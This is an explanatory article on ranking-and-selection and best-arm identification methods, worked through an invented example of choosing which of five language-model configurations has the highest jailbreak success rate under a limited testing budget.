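# Ranking and selection for finding the riskiest AI model or configuration with a limited number of test runs

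## What is the problem of picking the riskiest candidate from noisy runs?

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics and computer simulation that deals with finding the best of several options when researchers can only estimate each option's quality from measurements that vary by chance. Machine learning researchers call the same task best-arm identification. It arises in AI testing whenever an evaluator has several models, or several configurations of one model, and wants to find the most dangerous one before time or money runs out.

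In the basic problem, an evaluator must pick the riskiest of k candidates after a limited number of runs. Each candidate has an unknown true mean risk score, which is the average it would get over an endless series of tests. A run puts one candidate through one test and records one score. Two runs of the same candidate often give different scores, because a language model picks its words partly at random and some tests are harder than others.

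Simulation researchers call the candidates systems, alternatives or designs, and they call the runs replications or samples. Machine learning researchers call a candidate an "arm" and a run a "pull", after the levers of slot machines. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) defines the best alternative as the one with the largest (or smallest) mean. Here a higher score means more risk, so the "best" candidate of the literature is the riskiest one. If a higher score instead indicates safety, as a high refusal rate does, the evaluator only has to reverse the sign of the scores. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (Glynn and Juneja, 2018) uses the same sign change to turn a search for the largest mean into a search for the smallest.

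### Five configurations and 1,000 runs

In an invented example, a developer has five configurations of one language model, A to E, which differ in their standing instructions and safety filters. A run is one attempt to trick a configuration into giving forbidden help, and it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A configuration's true mean is therefore its true attack success rate, the share of such attempts that would succeed in the long run. These rates are 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.12 for D and 0.10 for E, but the developer does not know them and can pay for only 1,000 runs in total. The obvious plan is to give each configuration 200 runs and name the one with the highest observed rate as the riskiest.

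How far an observed rate typically falls from the true rate depends on the number of runs and on how much single scores vary. The variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between a single score and the true mean. For scores of 0 and 1 with true mean p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for A. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n runs and the true mean, and it equals √(variance/n). For A at 200 runs, it is √(0.21/200), or about 0.032. An observed rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate, so A's will usually be between 0.24 and 0.36, and B's between 0.19 and 0.31. These ranges overlap from 0.24 to 0.31, which is more than half of each.

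*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) defines a candidate's gap as the highest true mean minus that candidate's own true mean. B's gap is 0.05. If the runs are independent, the variances of the two averages add, so the standard error of A's observed lead over B is √(0.032² + 0.031²), or about 0.045. A's true lead is therefore only slightly larger than one standard error, and under the usual bell-curve approximation, B comes out ahead about 13% of the time.

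| Configuration | True rate | Gap | Expected successes in 200 runs | Standard error | Chance of outscoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | – | 60 | 0.032 | – |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.031 | about 13% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.028 | about 1% |
| D | 0.12 | 0.18 | 24 | 0.023 | below 0.01% |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.021 | below 0.01% |

The developer would see no sign of the mistake in the results. When B finishes first, its observed rate averages about 0.28 and A's about 0.26, each only a little more than one standard error from its true rate. The winner's observed rate is also likely to be too high, because a candidate that comes first has often been lucky. Adding candidates makes a mistake more likely, because each close rival could outscore A by chance. If A were compared with ten configurations as risky as B, each with 200 runs, the chance that at least one of them outscored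 A would be nearly a half.

More runs help, but the number needed rises steeply as the gap between candidates shrinks. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recall the rule that telling two means apart takes a number of samples of the order of 1/gap². In the example, about 100 runs each for A and C bring the chance of C outscoring A down to 5%. B's gap is half of C's, so reaching 5% for B takes about 430 runs each, or 860 of the 1,000 runs. Audibert and colleagues extend the rule to many candidates: finding the best one takes a number of samples of the order of the sum of 1/gap² over all the others, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. For B to E that sum is about 556, of which B alone contributes 400. The sum is only an order of magnitude, not the number of runs required, but it shows that most of the difficulty lies in telling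 A and B apart.

The order of the candidates is easier to learn than their exact scores. Glynn and Juneja point out that the error of an average of n runs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, while the probability that the wrong candidate has the highest average falls exponentially in n, provided that extreme scores are rare enough (with scores of 0 and 1 they cannot occur at all). If the developer gave A and B 800 runs each instead of 200, the standard errors would only halve, but the chance of B outscoring A would drop from 13% to a little over 1%. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure which configuration is the riskiest without knowing precisely how risky it is.

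### What a procedure consists of

The plan of 200 runs each is one procedure among many. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, describe any such procedure by three rules:

- The sampling rule picks the candidate for the next run, and it may use only the scores seen so far.
- The stopping rule ends the testing.
- The recommendation rule names a candidate on the strength of all the scores.

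In the developer's plan, the sampling rule is to test A to E in rotation, the stopping rule is to stop after run 1,000, and the recommendation rule is to name the configuration with the highest observed rate. The stopping rule matters a great deal when the evaluator fixes the permitted error and keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, but little when the budget is fixed in advance. Hong and colleagues observe that once a fixed budget is used up, one can always pick the candidate with the largest sample mean, so the key issue is how to allocate the runs.

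The example supports them. After only 50 runs each, D has about a 1% chance of being ahead of A, and E's chance is lower still. An even split still gives D and E another 300 runs between them, which do very little to settle whether A or B is riskier. A developer who knew the true rates would have used most of those 300 runs on other candidates. But the developer has to use the same noisy runs to work out which candidates can be ruled out, and a configuration that looks harmless after 50 attempts may just have been lucky. This dilemma hardly arises with two candidates, where Audibert and colleagues treat an even split followed by picking the higher average as the optimal solution, at least for scores between 0 and 1. With three or more candidates, a sampling rule can do better by using the scores as they come in.

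### From wheat to simulation to machine learning

In the 1940s, agricultural and medical researchers compared varieties of grain or drug treatments with a test of homogeneity, which checks whether the data are compatible with all the means being equal. Ranking and selection began with the complaint that this test gave experimenters no guidance on what to do after it rejected equality. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, trace the complaint to Paulson (1949), in *A Multiple Decision Procedure for Certain Problems in the Analysis of Variance*. Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, likewise remark that the experimenter's problems begin when equality is rejected.

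With 200 runs for each of the five configurations, a test of homogeneity would almost always report a significant difference, chiefly because D and E are so much safer than A. The developer would learn that the configurations are not all alike, which was hardly in doubt, but would learn nothing about whether to worry first about A or B.

Paulson sorted the candidates into a "superior" and an "inferior" group. According to Fu and Henderson, he also suggested several kinds of guarantee that an experimenter might want, but gave no practical sampling rules for achieving them. Fu and Henderson think this may be why the credit for founding the field usually goes to two slightly later authors, who supplied the first provable guarantees. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, treated the comparison of k means as a ranking problem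 and worked out how many observations each candidate needs for a desired probability of getting the ranking right. Shanti Gupta's 1956 procedure instead returns a group of candidates, as small as possible, that contains the best one with at least a probability chosen beforehand. A developer with time to examine two configurations closely might well prefer a group of two to a single choice with a 13% chance of being wrong.

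Experiments on crops and patients took a long time, so researchers ran them in batches, and early selection procedures made a decision only at the end of a planned stage. Hong and colleagues describe how, from the 1990s, computer simulation let researchers generate samples quickly and one after another, which favoured sequential procedures that use scores as they arrive. The idea of applying selection methods to simulation dates from the early 1960s, but Fu and Henderson attribute its slow uptake to the small number of candidates the methods could handle. Within a reasonable budget, the guarantees typically held for ten candidates or fewer, and simulation users had more. Evaluating a language model is more like simulation than a field trial because runs are short and their results can guide the next run, although a long agentic task with human grading is somewhat closer to a field trial.

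Computer scientists came to the problem separately, through the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must decide which lever to pull next. Kaufmann and colleagues date the bandit model to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on medical trials, and note that statisticians had been studying how to identify the best arm since the 1950s. Fu and Henderson judge that, despite these common roots, the two communities exchanged few ideas. Simulation researchers typically assume that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown variance, whereas researchers in best-arm identification typically assume that scores lie within known bounds or have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Scores for an attack that either succeeds or fails fit the second set of assumptions exactly.

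### Selection and the pursuit of reward

Most bandit research aims to maximize the gambler's winnings during play, rather than to identify the best machine. Every pull of an inferior machine is therefore a loss, and researchers call the running total of these losses the cumulative regret. If a developer treated each successful attack as a reward, using all 1,000 runs on A would yield 300 successes on average, while the even division yields 194. A bandit algorithm is designed to reduce that shortfall of 106. The shortfall doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which configuration is the riskiest, because a run on E counts the same toward the limit as a run on A, and a successful attack in the laboratory matters no more than a failed one except as evidence.

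Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are ill and the test is also their treatment, so giving too many of them the worse drug harms them. A cosmetics company tests its creams before selling any, and cares about the quality of the one it finally sells. Safety testing before deployment is like the second case. The relevant loss is the difference in true risk between the riskiest candidate and the one the evaluator names. Bubeck and colleagues call this kind of loss the simple regret.

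Bubeck and colleagues prove that earning reward conflicts with identifying the best candidate, even though an algorithm must find the best candidate in order to exploit it. Suppose a strategy keeps its average cumulative regret after n runs below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the true success rates are. Then for any set of three or more distinct success rates below 1, there is an ordering of the candidates for which the average simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·e^(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. This lower bound rises as ε(n) gets smaller. Good reward-seeking algorithms keep ε(n) to the logarithm of n, so the bound falls only as a power of n. Dividing the runs evenly makes cumulative regret grow in proportion to n, but simple regret then falls exponentially.

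In the example, A has about a 3% chance of resisting its first ten attacks. If it does, an algorithm designed to maximize successful attacks will test B and C instead and rarely return to A, so A's misleadingly low score can go uncorrected for a long time. Audibert and colleagues describe the same failure in strategies that explore too little. If the best arm does poorly at first, the strategy stops drawing it and ends up recommending another.

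It is less clear how much this matters at 1,000 runs. The theorem is relevant when n is large. For small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues also found, by analysis and in simulations, that some strategies designed for low cumulative regret select better than strategies whose simple regret falls exponentially. Reward-seeking algorithms at least stop wasting runs on candidates like D and E. With a gap of only 0.05 between A and B, 1,000 runs may well be a moderate number, so the case against borrowing a reward-seeking algorithm is strongest for evaluators who can do far more runs.

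## What counts as a good selection?

If the developer names B as the riskiest configuration after the 1,000 runs, that is a fairly small mistake, because B's true attack success rate is 0.25 and A's is 0.30. Naming E, whose true rate is 0.10, would be far worse. Some measures of selection quality count these two mistakes equally, and others weight them by size.

The common measures all start from the shortfall S, which is 0 after a correct selection and otherwise equals the gap of the wrongly selected candidate. S could differ if the whole exercise were repeated, so each measure is an average over hypothetical repeats. Below, E[…] is this average, P(…) is a probability, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

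- Probability of correct selection: PCS = P(S = 0) = 1 − E[1(S > 0)]. Every mistake costs 1, whatever its size, which statisticians call a 0-1 loss.
- Probability of good selection: PGS = P(S ≤ δ) = 1 − E[1(S > δ)]. A mistake costs nothing if S is within a tolerance δ, and 1 if it is larger.
- Expected opportunity cost: EOC = E[S]. The loss is linear, so missing the riskiest candidate by 0.20 costs four times as much as missing it by 0.05.

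*New Developments in Ranking and Selection* (Branke, Chick and Schmidt, 2005) defines the probability of correct selection (PCS) and the expected opportunity cost (EOC) as expectations of a loss. EOC is the average simple regret. Hong and colleagues note that a guarantee on the probability of good selection (PGS) is what the bandit literature calls "probably approximately correct" selection.

### The measures on the five configurations

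A wrong configuration can finish first only if it outscores A, so the chance of naming B is at most the chance that B outscores A. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) uses this fact to replace an awkward integral with a simple upper bound. For normally distributed averages, EOC is at most the sum, over all the wrong candidates, of gap × Φ(−gap/standard error), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and the standard error is that of the candidate's difference from A. The same sum without the gap factor is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong selection. With 200 runs each, the sums are as follows.

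| Named instead of A | Shortfall S | Chance of outscoring A | Chance × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.0066 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| D or E | 0.18 or 0.20 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Sum | | 0.141 | 0.0076 |

The probability of a wrong selection is therefore about 0.14, and PCS is about 0.86. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where B and C both outscore A; correcting for this lowers it to about 0.134. EOC is about 0.0076, or three quarters of a percentage point of attack success. With a tolerance of 0.06, B counts as a good selection, so PGS is at least 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.04, B no longer counts, and PGS drops to 0.86, the same as PCS.

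As the gap between two candidates shrinks, PCS falls towards one half, but each mistake also matters less, which EOC takes into account. Chick and colleagues show that when one comparison decides the choice, EOC is greatest at a gap of about 0.75 standard errors, where the chance of a mistake is 23% and EOC is 0.17 standard errors. With 200 runs each, the standard error of A's lead over B is 0.045, so the EOC of that comparison would be below about 0.008 for any gap, provided the standard error stayed much the same.

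The developer cannot calculate any of these figures, because they depend on the true rates. Branke and colleagues distinguish these frequentist measures, which treat the true rates as fixed and describe what would happen if the runs were repeated, from Bayesian measures, which treat the observed scores as fixed and average over the true rates that could plausibly have produced them. The developer can calculate and report Bayesian measures at the end of testing. Suppose B scores 0.28 and A scores 0.26 after 200 runs each, and the developer began with no opinion about either. The probability that B is riskier is then about 0.67, and the expected shortfall from naming B is about 0.0095.

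### Which measure suits a safety team

The probability of correct selection (PCS) suits cases where every wrong selection is equally harmful. For example, an evaluator might plan to announce that one company's model is the most dangerous on the market. If another model is more dangerous, the announcement is false no matter how small the difference.

In most internal testing, a configuration close to the riskiest is good enough. A team planning several weeks of expert attack on one configuration would learn nearly as much from one whose true rate is 0.01 below the highest, and PGS counts that choice as good. *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) argues that guarantees on PGS are superior to the more popular guarantees on PCS, which apply only when the best candidate leads by a stated margin. The weakness of PGS is that it can depend heavily on the chosen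 tolerance. Moving the tolerance from 0.04 to 0.06 completely changes the verdict on the developer's plan, and there may be no good reason to choose one value over the other.

EOC has no such cutoff, and it makes sense when harm grows in proportion to the risk that the team overlooks. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, suggested that EOC may fit business decisions better than PCS does. In safety work, that proportionality is an assumption that may not hold. A procedure with a 1% chance of missing the riskiest candidate by 0.50, and no other mistakes, has an EOC of 0.005. This is lower than the developer's 0.0076, even though nearly all of the developer's EOC comes from confusing A with B. A team that fears a rare but very large miss should also check PGS with a wide tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.15, the first procedure has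 a PGS of 99%, and the developer's plan is above 99.99%.

The choice of measure also affects how long testing lasts if the team stops once the evidence is good enough. Branke and colleagues compared stopping rules in simulations with normally distributed scores, using 100,000 repetitions per setting. When they drew the true means at random, the two best candidates were often nearly tied, so a rule that required a high PCS with no tolerance made testing run far too long. A rule based on EOC avoided this problem and came very close to its target EOC. It also needed only that one target, instead of both an error level and a tolerance. Rules based on PGS could be even more efficient with the right tolerance, but Branke and colleagues had no general way to find it.

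### Fixed budget, fixed precision and the price of a mistake

The developer has a fixed budget of 1,000 runs and wants to make the expected loss as small as possible. In a fixed-precision problem, the evaluator instead sets the permitted loss, such as a 5% chance of a wrong selection, and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible. The permitted loss can also be an EOC. Chick and Wu (2005), in *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, analysed procedures that keep EOC below a limit chosen beforehand.

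Neither approach offers any help in choosing the budget or the permitted error. Chick and colleagues ask whether the error level should really be the same when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. They describe a further way to pose the task, the "economics of selection", which sets no limit on either quantity and minimises their sum:

expected cost of the runs + expected opportunity cost of the selection.

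The idea goes back to Herman Chernoff's 1961 work on sequential testing. In the worked example, one option has an unknown mean and the alternative is worth exactly 0. Each run costs 1, and single scores have a standard deviation of 100,000. Before any testing, the decision maker thinks the unknown mean is equally likely to be above or below 0, and the standard deviation of that belief is about 45,000.

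Choosing without any runs would lose about 17,800 on average. The best fixed number of runs is 207, which reduces the expected loss to about 212 and gives a total cost, including the runs, of 418.6. If runs cost an eighth as much, the best number rises to 594 and the total falls to 148.9. Deciding after each run whether another is worth its cost lowers the total further. At the original cost per run, this sequential method stops after about 119 runs on average, with a total cost of about 195, although the number of runs varies widely.

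With 207 runs, the sample average points to the wrong option 39% of the time if the true mean is 2,000, well above the customary 5%. Lowering the error rate to 5% would take about 6,760 runs, which would cost roughly 6,550 more and reduce the expected loss by only about 205. A difference of 2,000 is small compared with the differences the decision maker thought likely, and a mistake of that size costs little. Chick and colleagues calculate that meeting the 5% standard at this gap would be worthwhile only if a run cost less than 1/1,030. The right error rate depends on the cost of a run and the cost of a mistake, so a customary 5% or a round budget of 1,000 runs will match it only by chance.

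The sequential version has no single error level. It requires stronger evidence to stop early than to stop late, because an early stop happens when the difference looks large, and being wrong about a large difference has serious consequences.

Chick and colleagues simulated five candidates over a wide range of prices per run, and no procedure had the lowest total cost for every arrangement of means and variances. A two-stage version of their approach did reasonably well throughout. Their fully sequential version sometimes stopped too early when runs were cheap, because its stopping rule accounts for the benefit of only one more run.

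A bigger obstacle for a safety team is that the two costs must be in the same unit. In commerce that unit is money. For clinical trials, one suggestion is to count the patients who receive the worse treatment during the trial and those who would receive it afterwards if the trial picked wrongly. A safety team would have to put a price on each percentage point of overlooked attack success, which few would find easy. But it can calculate how high that price must be to justify more runs. Doubling the developer's budget to 400 runs each would cut EOC from about 0.0076 to 0.0029. At $2 a run, the extra 1,000 runs cost $2,000, so they are worth buying if the developer values a percentage point at more than about $4,300. That figure uses the true rates, which the developer would have to estimate in practice.

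### What the riskiest candidate's name leaves open

Whether a selection is correct depends only on how the configurations rank. A is the riskiest of the five at a true rate of 0.30, and it would still be the riskiest if every rate were a hundred times smaller. Deciding whether A is safe enough to release requires a separate test that compares its rate with a limit, and that test may need more or fewer runs. If the limit is 0.05, all five configurations exceed it by a wide margin, so the small difference between A and B doesn't affect the release decision.

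A team combines the two tasks when it tests only the named candidate against the limit and treats a pass as clearing the rest. This works if the selection was correct. If the limit is 0.27 and the team has mistakenly named B, whose true rate is 0.25, then B passes and the team also clears A, whose true rate of 0.30 is over the limit.

The winning candidate's score tends to overstate its risk, because candidates whose scores are high by chance are more likely to win. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this "winner's curse" in online experiments that compare versions of a product. Suppose two configurations both have a true rate of 0.30 and get 200 runs each, so each average has a standard error of 0.032. If the averages are independent and roughly normal, the higher one exceeds the true rate by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 1.8 percentage points. With five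 such configurations, the highest average exceeds it by 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 3.8 points.

Berman and colleagues separate two errors in the winner's observed score. It may exceed the winner's own true mean, and it may exceed the highest true mean among the candidates. The first error is larger by exactly the shortfall S, so the two are equal when the candidates are tied. With only A and B, and 200 runs each, the top score averages 0.95 points above the true rate of whichever configuration scored highest, but only 0.29 points above A's true rate. The 0.66-point difference is the EOC of choosing between them. The top score can therefore be close to the highest true rate in the set and still noticeably overstate the true rate of the configuration that received it.

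An overstated risk can mislead a developer, even though it errs on the side of caution. Suppose the developer changes the filter on the winner of the five-way tie in a way that has no effect, and then tests it again. The observed rate will fall by 3.8 points on average, so the useless change will look like an improvement. The bias reverses when a team looks for the safest configuration to deploy. The lowest of five tied scores will average about 0.262, which makes that configuration look safer than it is.

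Ordinary confidence intervals do not solve the problem, because they do not account for how the candidate was chosen. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out that this invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty for the machine learning model that performs best in a comparison. They offer a corrected method that also works when the candidates' scores depend on one another, which is useful when no more testing is possible.

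If the team can still test, the simplest remedy is to give the named candidate fresh runs and estimate its risk from those alone. Because these runs played no part in the selection, luck in the selection cannot inflate the estimate. But runs saved for this purpose cannot help to choose the candidate. Berman and colleagues describe this trade-off for sample splitting in general. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 runs, each configuration gets 160 in the selection stage. The bound on the probability of a wrong selection then rises from 0.14 to about 0.18, and the bound on EOC rises from 0.0076 to about 0.0098.

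Even 200 fresh runs may not be enough for a decision about release. If A's true rate is 0.30, 200 runs typically give a range of about 0.24 to 0.36, which is too wide to show whether the rate exceeds a limit of 0.25. Narrowing the range to 0.05 on either side of the estimate takes about 320 fresh runs. That would leave 136 runs per configuration for the selection, and B would then outscore A about 18% of the time.

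## How can a selection come with a guarantee?

The developer of configurations A to E wants a fixed-precision procedure that keeps the chance of a wrong selection at or below α (say, 5%), whatever the true attack success rates are. No ordinary test with a preset number of runs can guarantee this, because the two riskiest configurations may be almost equally risky.

Suppose A's true rate is 0.30 and B's is 0.299. With 200 runs each, A finishes ahead of B only about 51% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 1.1 million runs each. Even that many would be too few if the gap were 0.0001. Hong and colleagues explain the general problem by treating selection as a set of tests, one per candidate, of whether that candidate is the riskiest. For a 5% error limit, the probability of naming A must be at least 95% when A is ahead and at most 5% when A is behind, however small the gap. In most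 tests this probability changes continuously with the true rates, so it cannot jump from 5% to 95% where A and B tie.

Bechhofer's 1954 paper removed the obstacle by leaving near ties out of the guarantee. The evaluator picks δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and PCS has to reach 1 − α only when the riskiest candidate leads all the others by at least δ. The probability of naming A can then climb gradually from 5% to 95% as A goes from δ behind to δ ahead. Simulation researchers call the cases where the true lead is smaller than δ the indifference zone, and all other cases the preference zone.

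### Bechhofer's sample size

Bechhofer's procedure runs every candidate n times and selects the one with the highest average score. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same known variance σ² for all candidates. The difference between the riskiest candidate's average and any other candidate's then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Since the true difference is at least δ, the other candidate can have the higher average only if sampling error shifts the difference by more than δ, which is (δ/σ)√(n/2) standard errors.

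With k − 1 rivals, a wrong selection requires at least one of them to be this lucky. Let h be the number that the largest of k − 1 standard normal variables stays below with probability 1 − α. These variables have pairwise correlations of 1/2, because every comparison includes the riskiest candidate's average. The error is at most α if (δ/σ)√(n/2) is at least h, so each candidate needs

n = 2h²σ²/δ² runs, rounded up.

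The error reaches α only when every rival is exactly δ behind the riskiest candidate. Moving a rival further back makes it less likely to come out ahead, so this is the hardest case that the guarantee covers. Bechhofer named it the least favourable configuration, where "configuration" means a pattern of true means and not a version of a model. (When scores are 0 or 1, the variance changes with the success rate, so the hardest case also depends on how high the rates are.)

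For the developer's five configurations, with δ = 0.05 and a PCS of 95%, h is about 2.16. The variance of a score of 0 or 1 is at most 0.25, so the formula gives 934 runs each, or 4,670 in total. Halving δ would quadruple the number to 3,734 each. Doubling the number of configurations to ten would increase the runs per configuration much less, to about 1,170, because h would rise only to about 2.42.

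Suppose the developer has only 200 runs for each candidate. Chick and colleagues point out that Bechhofer's formula links each error level to one sample size, so it can also be used in reverse when the budget is fixed. Here, a PCS of 95% can be guaranteed only if δ is raised to hσ√(2/n), or about 0.108. If δ stays at 0.05, the guaranteed PCS drops to about 63%. The developer's actual PCS is about 86%, because C, D and E are much safer than in the least favourable configuration, where all four other candidates would be only 0.05 behind A.

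Hong and colleagues note that Bechhofer's procedure also guarantees PGS, with δ as the tolerance, whatever the true means are. Before running any tests, the developer can therefore say that, with 95% probability, the true rate of the configuration it names will be within 0.108 of the highest. The developer could instead report a group. Gupta's 1965 rule keeps every candidate whose average is within a distance d of the highest average. Eckman and Henderson (2018) explain in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* that the rule's guarantee of including the riskiest candidate holds for all true means. For the developer, d is also 0.108. If the observed rates equaled the true ones, the group would be A, B and C.

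### Rinott's procedure for unknown variances

If a grader scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, the evaluator has no tight limit on the variance in advance. In 1978, Rinott extended Bechhofer's approach to variances that are unknown and differ between candidates:

1. Give each candidate the same number of initial runs, n₀, and calculate the sample variance S² of its scores.
2. Set the candidate's total number of runs to h_R²S²/δ², rounded up, or to n₀ if that is larger.
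3. Carry out the remaining runs and name the candidate with the highest average over both stages.

The constant h_R depends on k, α and n₀. It is larger than √2·h, its counterpart in Bechhofer's formula, because the estimated variances may be too low. Candidates with higher variance get more runs. In the example, E's variance is 0.09 and A's is 0.21, so E gets about 43% as many runs as A. The total for δ = 0.05 is at least 2,800 runs, compared with 4,670 when the developer assumes a variance of 0.25 for every candidate.

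Rinott's procedure ignores the averages from the first stage, so a candidate that already looks harmless still gets its full number of runs. Chen, Chen and Kelton, in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation of Indifference-Zone-Selection Procedures*, attribute this waste to the assumption that the true means form the least favourable configuration. They describe a variant that replaces δ in step 2 with a candidate's observed distance from the leader whenever that distance is larger. If E trails by 0.20, its required number of runs falls to a sixteenth. In tests, this variant made slightly fewer correct selections than Rinott's procedure but usually stayed above the target. But it treats the first-stage averages as if they were the true means, so if the riskiest candidate happens to look safe in the first stage, it may not get enough runs to correct that impression.

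### Dropping candidates during testing

Paulson's 1964 procedure discards candidates as the evidence comes in. It breaks the selection into comparisons between pairs and allows each an error probability of α/(k − 1). By Bonferroni's inequality, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of any error in the riskiest candidate's k − 1 comparisons is at most α. In each round, every surviving candidate gets one more run. After n runs each, a candidate drops out if its total score trails another survivor's by at least a − λn, where λ is a number between 0 and δ and a = ln((k − 1)/α)·σ²/(δ − λ).

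Kim and Nelson (2001) adapted this to unknown and unequal variances, and used a tighter bound for each pair. Hong and colleagues set out the steps, which amount to the following:

1. Give every candidate n₀ runs. For each pair, calculate S², the sample variance of the differences between their scores.
2. Calculate c = (n₀ − 1)·[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].
3. After n runs each, drop any candidate whose average trails another survivor's by more than cS²/(2δn) − δ/2, or by any amount once this expression is negative.
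4. Give each survivor another run and repeat step 3 until only one is left.

A candidate's total score may trail by up to cS²/(2δ) − δn/2, a limit that falls in a straight line as n grows. If the difference between two candidates' totals is plotted against n, their limits form a triangle on its side, which closes at n = cS²/δ². Testing of the pair continues while the difference stays inside the triangle. With n₀ = 50, c is about 7.96. For A and B, the permitted deficit starts at about 32 successes and the triangle closes at about 1,270 runs each, so testing stops by then even if they are tied.

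If the variance estimates are accurate and each comparison follows its average course, then with δ = 0.05, E drops out after roughly 110 runs, D after 120, C after 240 and B after 420. The total is about 1,310 runs, less than half of what Rinott's procedure needs. Most of the saving comes from C, D and E, so elimination helps much less when all the candidates are close together.

### Doing without an indifference zone

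An evaluator who fears that the lead is small may set δ very low, which makes the procedure slow even if the lead turns out to be large. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) found a way to guarantee PCS for any lead above zero, if testing can continue for as long as necessary.

Their procedure also compares pairs and drops losers, but its limits widen over time instead of closing. For each pair, let t = n/S². A candidate drops out when the other's average is ahead and t times the difference between the averages exceeds √([c′ + ln(t + 1)]·(t + 1)), where c′ = −2·ln(2α/(k − 1)). This limit grows more slowly than t, so any real difference, however small, eventually crosses it. The limit also grows slightly faster than the largest chance swings in a long series, which the law of the iterated logarithm describes, and chance alone rarely crosses it. The probability of naming A can therefore jump at a tie,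 which is impossible with an ordinary test. However, if two candidates are exactly tied, testing may continue indefinitely.

The same rough calculation as before gives these numbers of runs until each configuration drops out:

| Configuration | Kim–Nelson, δ = 0.05 | Kim–Nelson, δ = 0.01 | Fan–Hong–Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 420 | 2,880 | 2,570 |
| C | 240 | 1,400 | 540 |
| D | 120 | 680 | 130 |
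| E | 110 | 580 | 100 |
| Total, with A tested as long as B | 1,310 | 8,420 | 5,910 |

A developer who correctly guesses that A leads by 0.05 does far better with Kim–Nelson, but one who sets δ = 0.01 as a precaution does better without an indifference zone, mainly because the obviously safer configurations drop out early. More recent procedures can run with or without an indifference zone, and *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) reports that they tend to outperform fully sequential procedures that require one.

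A guarantee on EOC needs no indifference zone either, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates adds almost nothing to EOC. Chick and colleagues restate a two-stage procedure by Chick and Wu that resembles Rinott's but sets each candidate's total number of runs to the larger of g²S² and n₀. Its EOC is at most ζ/g for all means and variances, where the constant ζ depends on k and n₀. Halving this limit requires doubling g, which takes about four times as many runs.

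### Frazier's tighter bound

Adding up the error probabilities of separate comparisons overstates the total probability of error, since several other candidates may outscore the riskiest one at the same time. The Kim–Nelson procedure relies on a lower bound on the probability of correct selection (PCS) that tends to be a poor approximation when there are many candidates (*Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion Exiting a Sphere*, 2021).

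An older procedure by Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel (1968) avoids the sum by considering all the candidates together. For the calculation, it assumes that one unknown candidate is exactly δ riskier than all the others, and computes each candidate's probability of being that one. For normal scores with a common variance, the probability for candidate i is proportional to e^(δTᵢ/σ²), where Tᵢ is its total score. Testing stops when one candidate's probability exceeds 1 − α. With δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.25, this happens when the leader is 22 successes ahead of four tied rivals, or 15 ahead if only one rival is close. After 300 runs each, Kim–Nelson would still require a lead of about 32 at the same variance.

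Frazier's 2014 procedure uses the same kind of probability but also eliminates weak candidates. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) describes the procedure's bound on PCS as tight if scores accumulate continuously, and almost tight if they arrive one run at a time. In the least favourable configuration, its PCS is therefore very close to the target instead of well above it. Unlike Kim–Nelson, it has no fixed limit on the number of runs, and Eckman and Henderson expect it to take longer when several candidates are tied for riskiest.

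### When a PCS guarantee does not give PGS

A procedure can meet the PCS guarantee and still choose badly in a near tie, which the guarantee does not cover, even though a near tie means there are more good candidates to choose from. Eckman and Henderson show this with a procedure designed to fail in near ties. It selects the leader if the leader's average is clearly ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise picks at random from the candidates outside the top two. With enough runs, it meets the PCS guarantee because a true lead of δ nearly always produces a clear observed lead.

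One version of this procedure runs each of the five configurations 2,395 times and counts a lead of more than about 0.019 as clear. If A and B both have a true rate of 0.30, usually neither leads by that much, and about 84% of the time the procedure names C, D or E, which are all bad selections when δ = 0.05.

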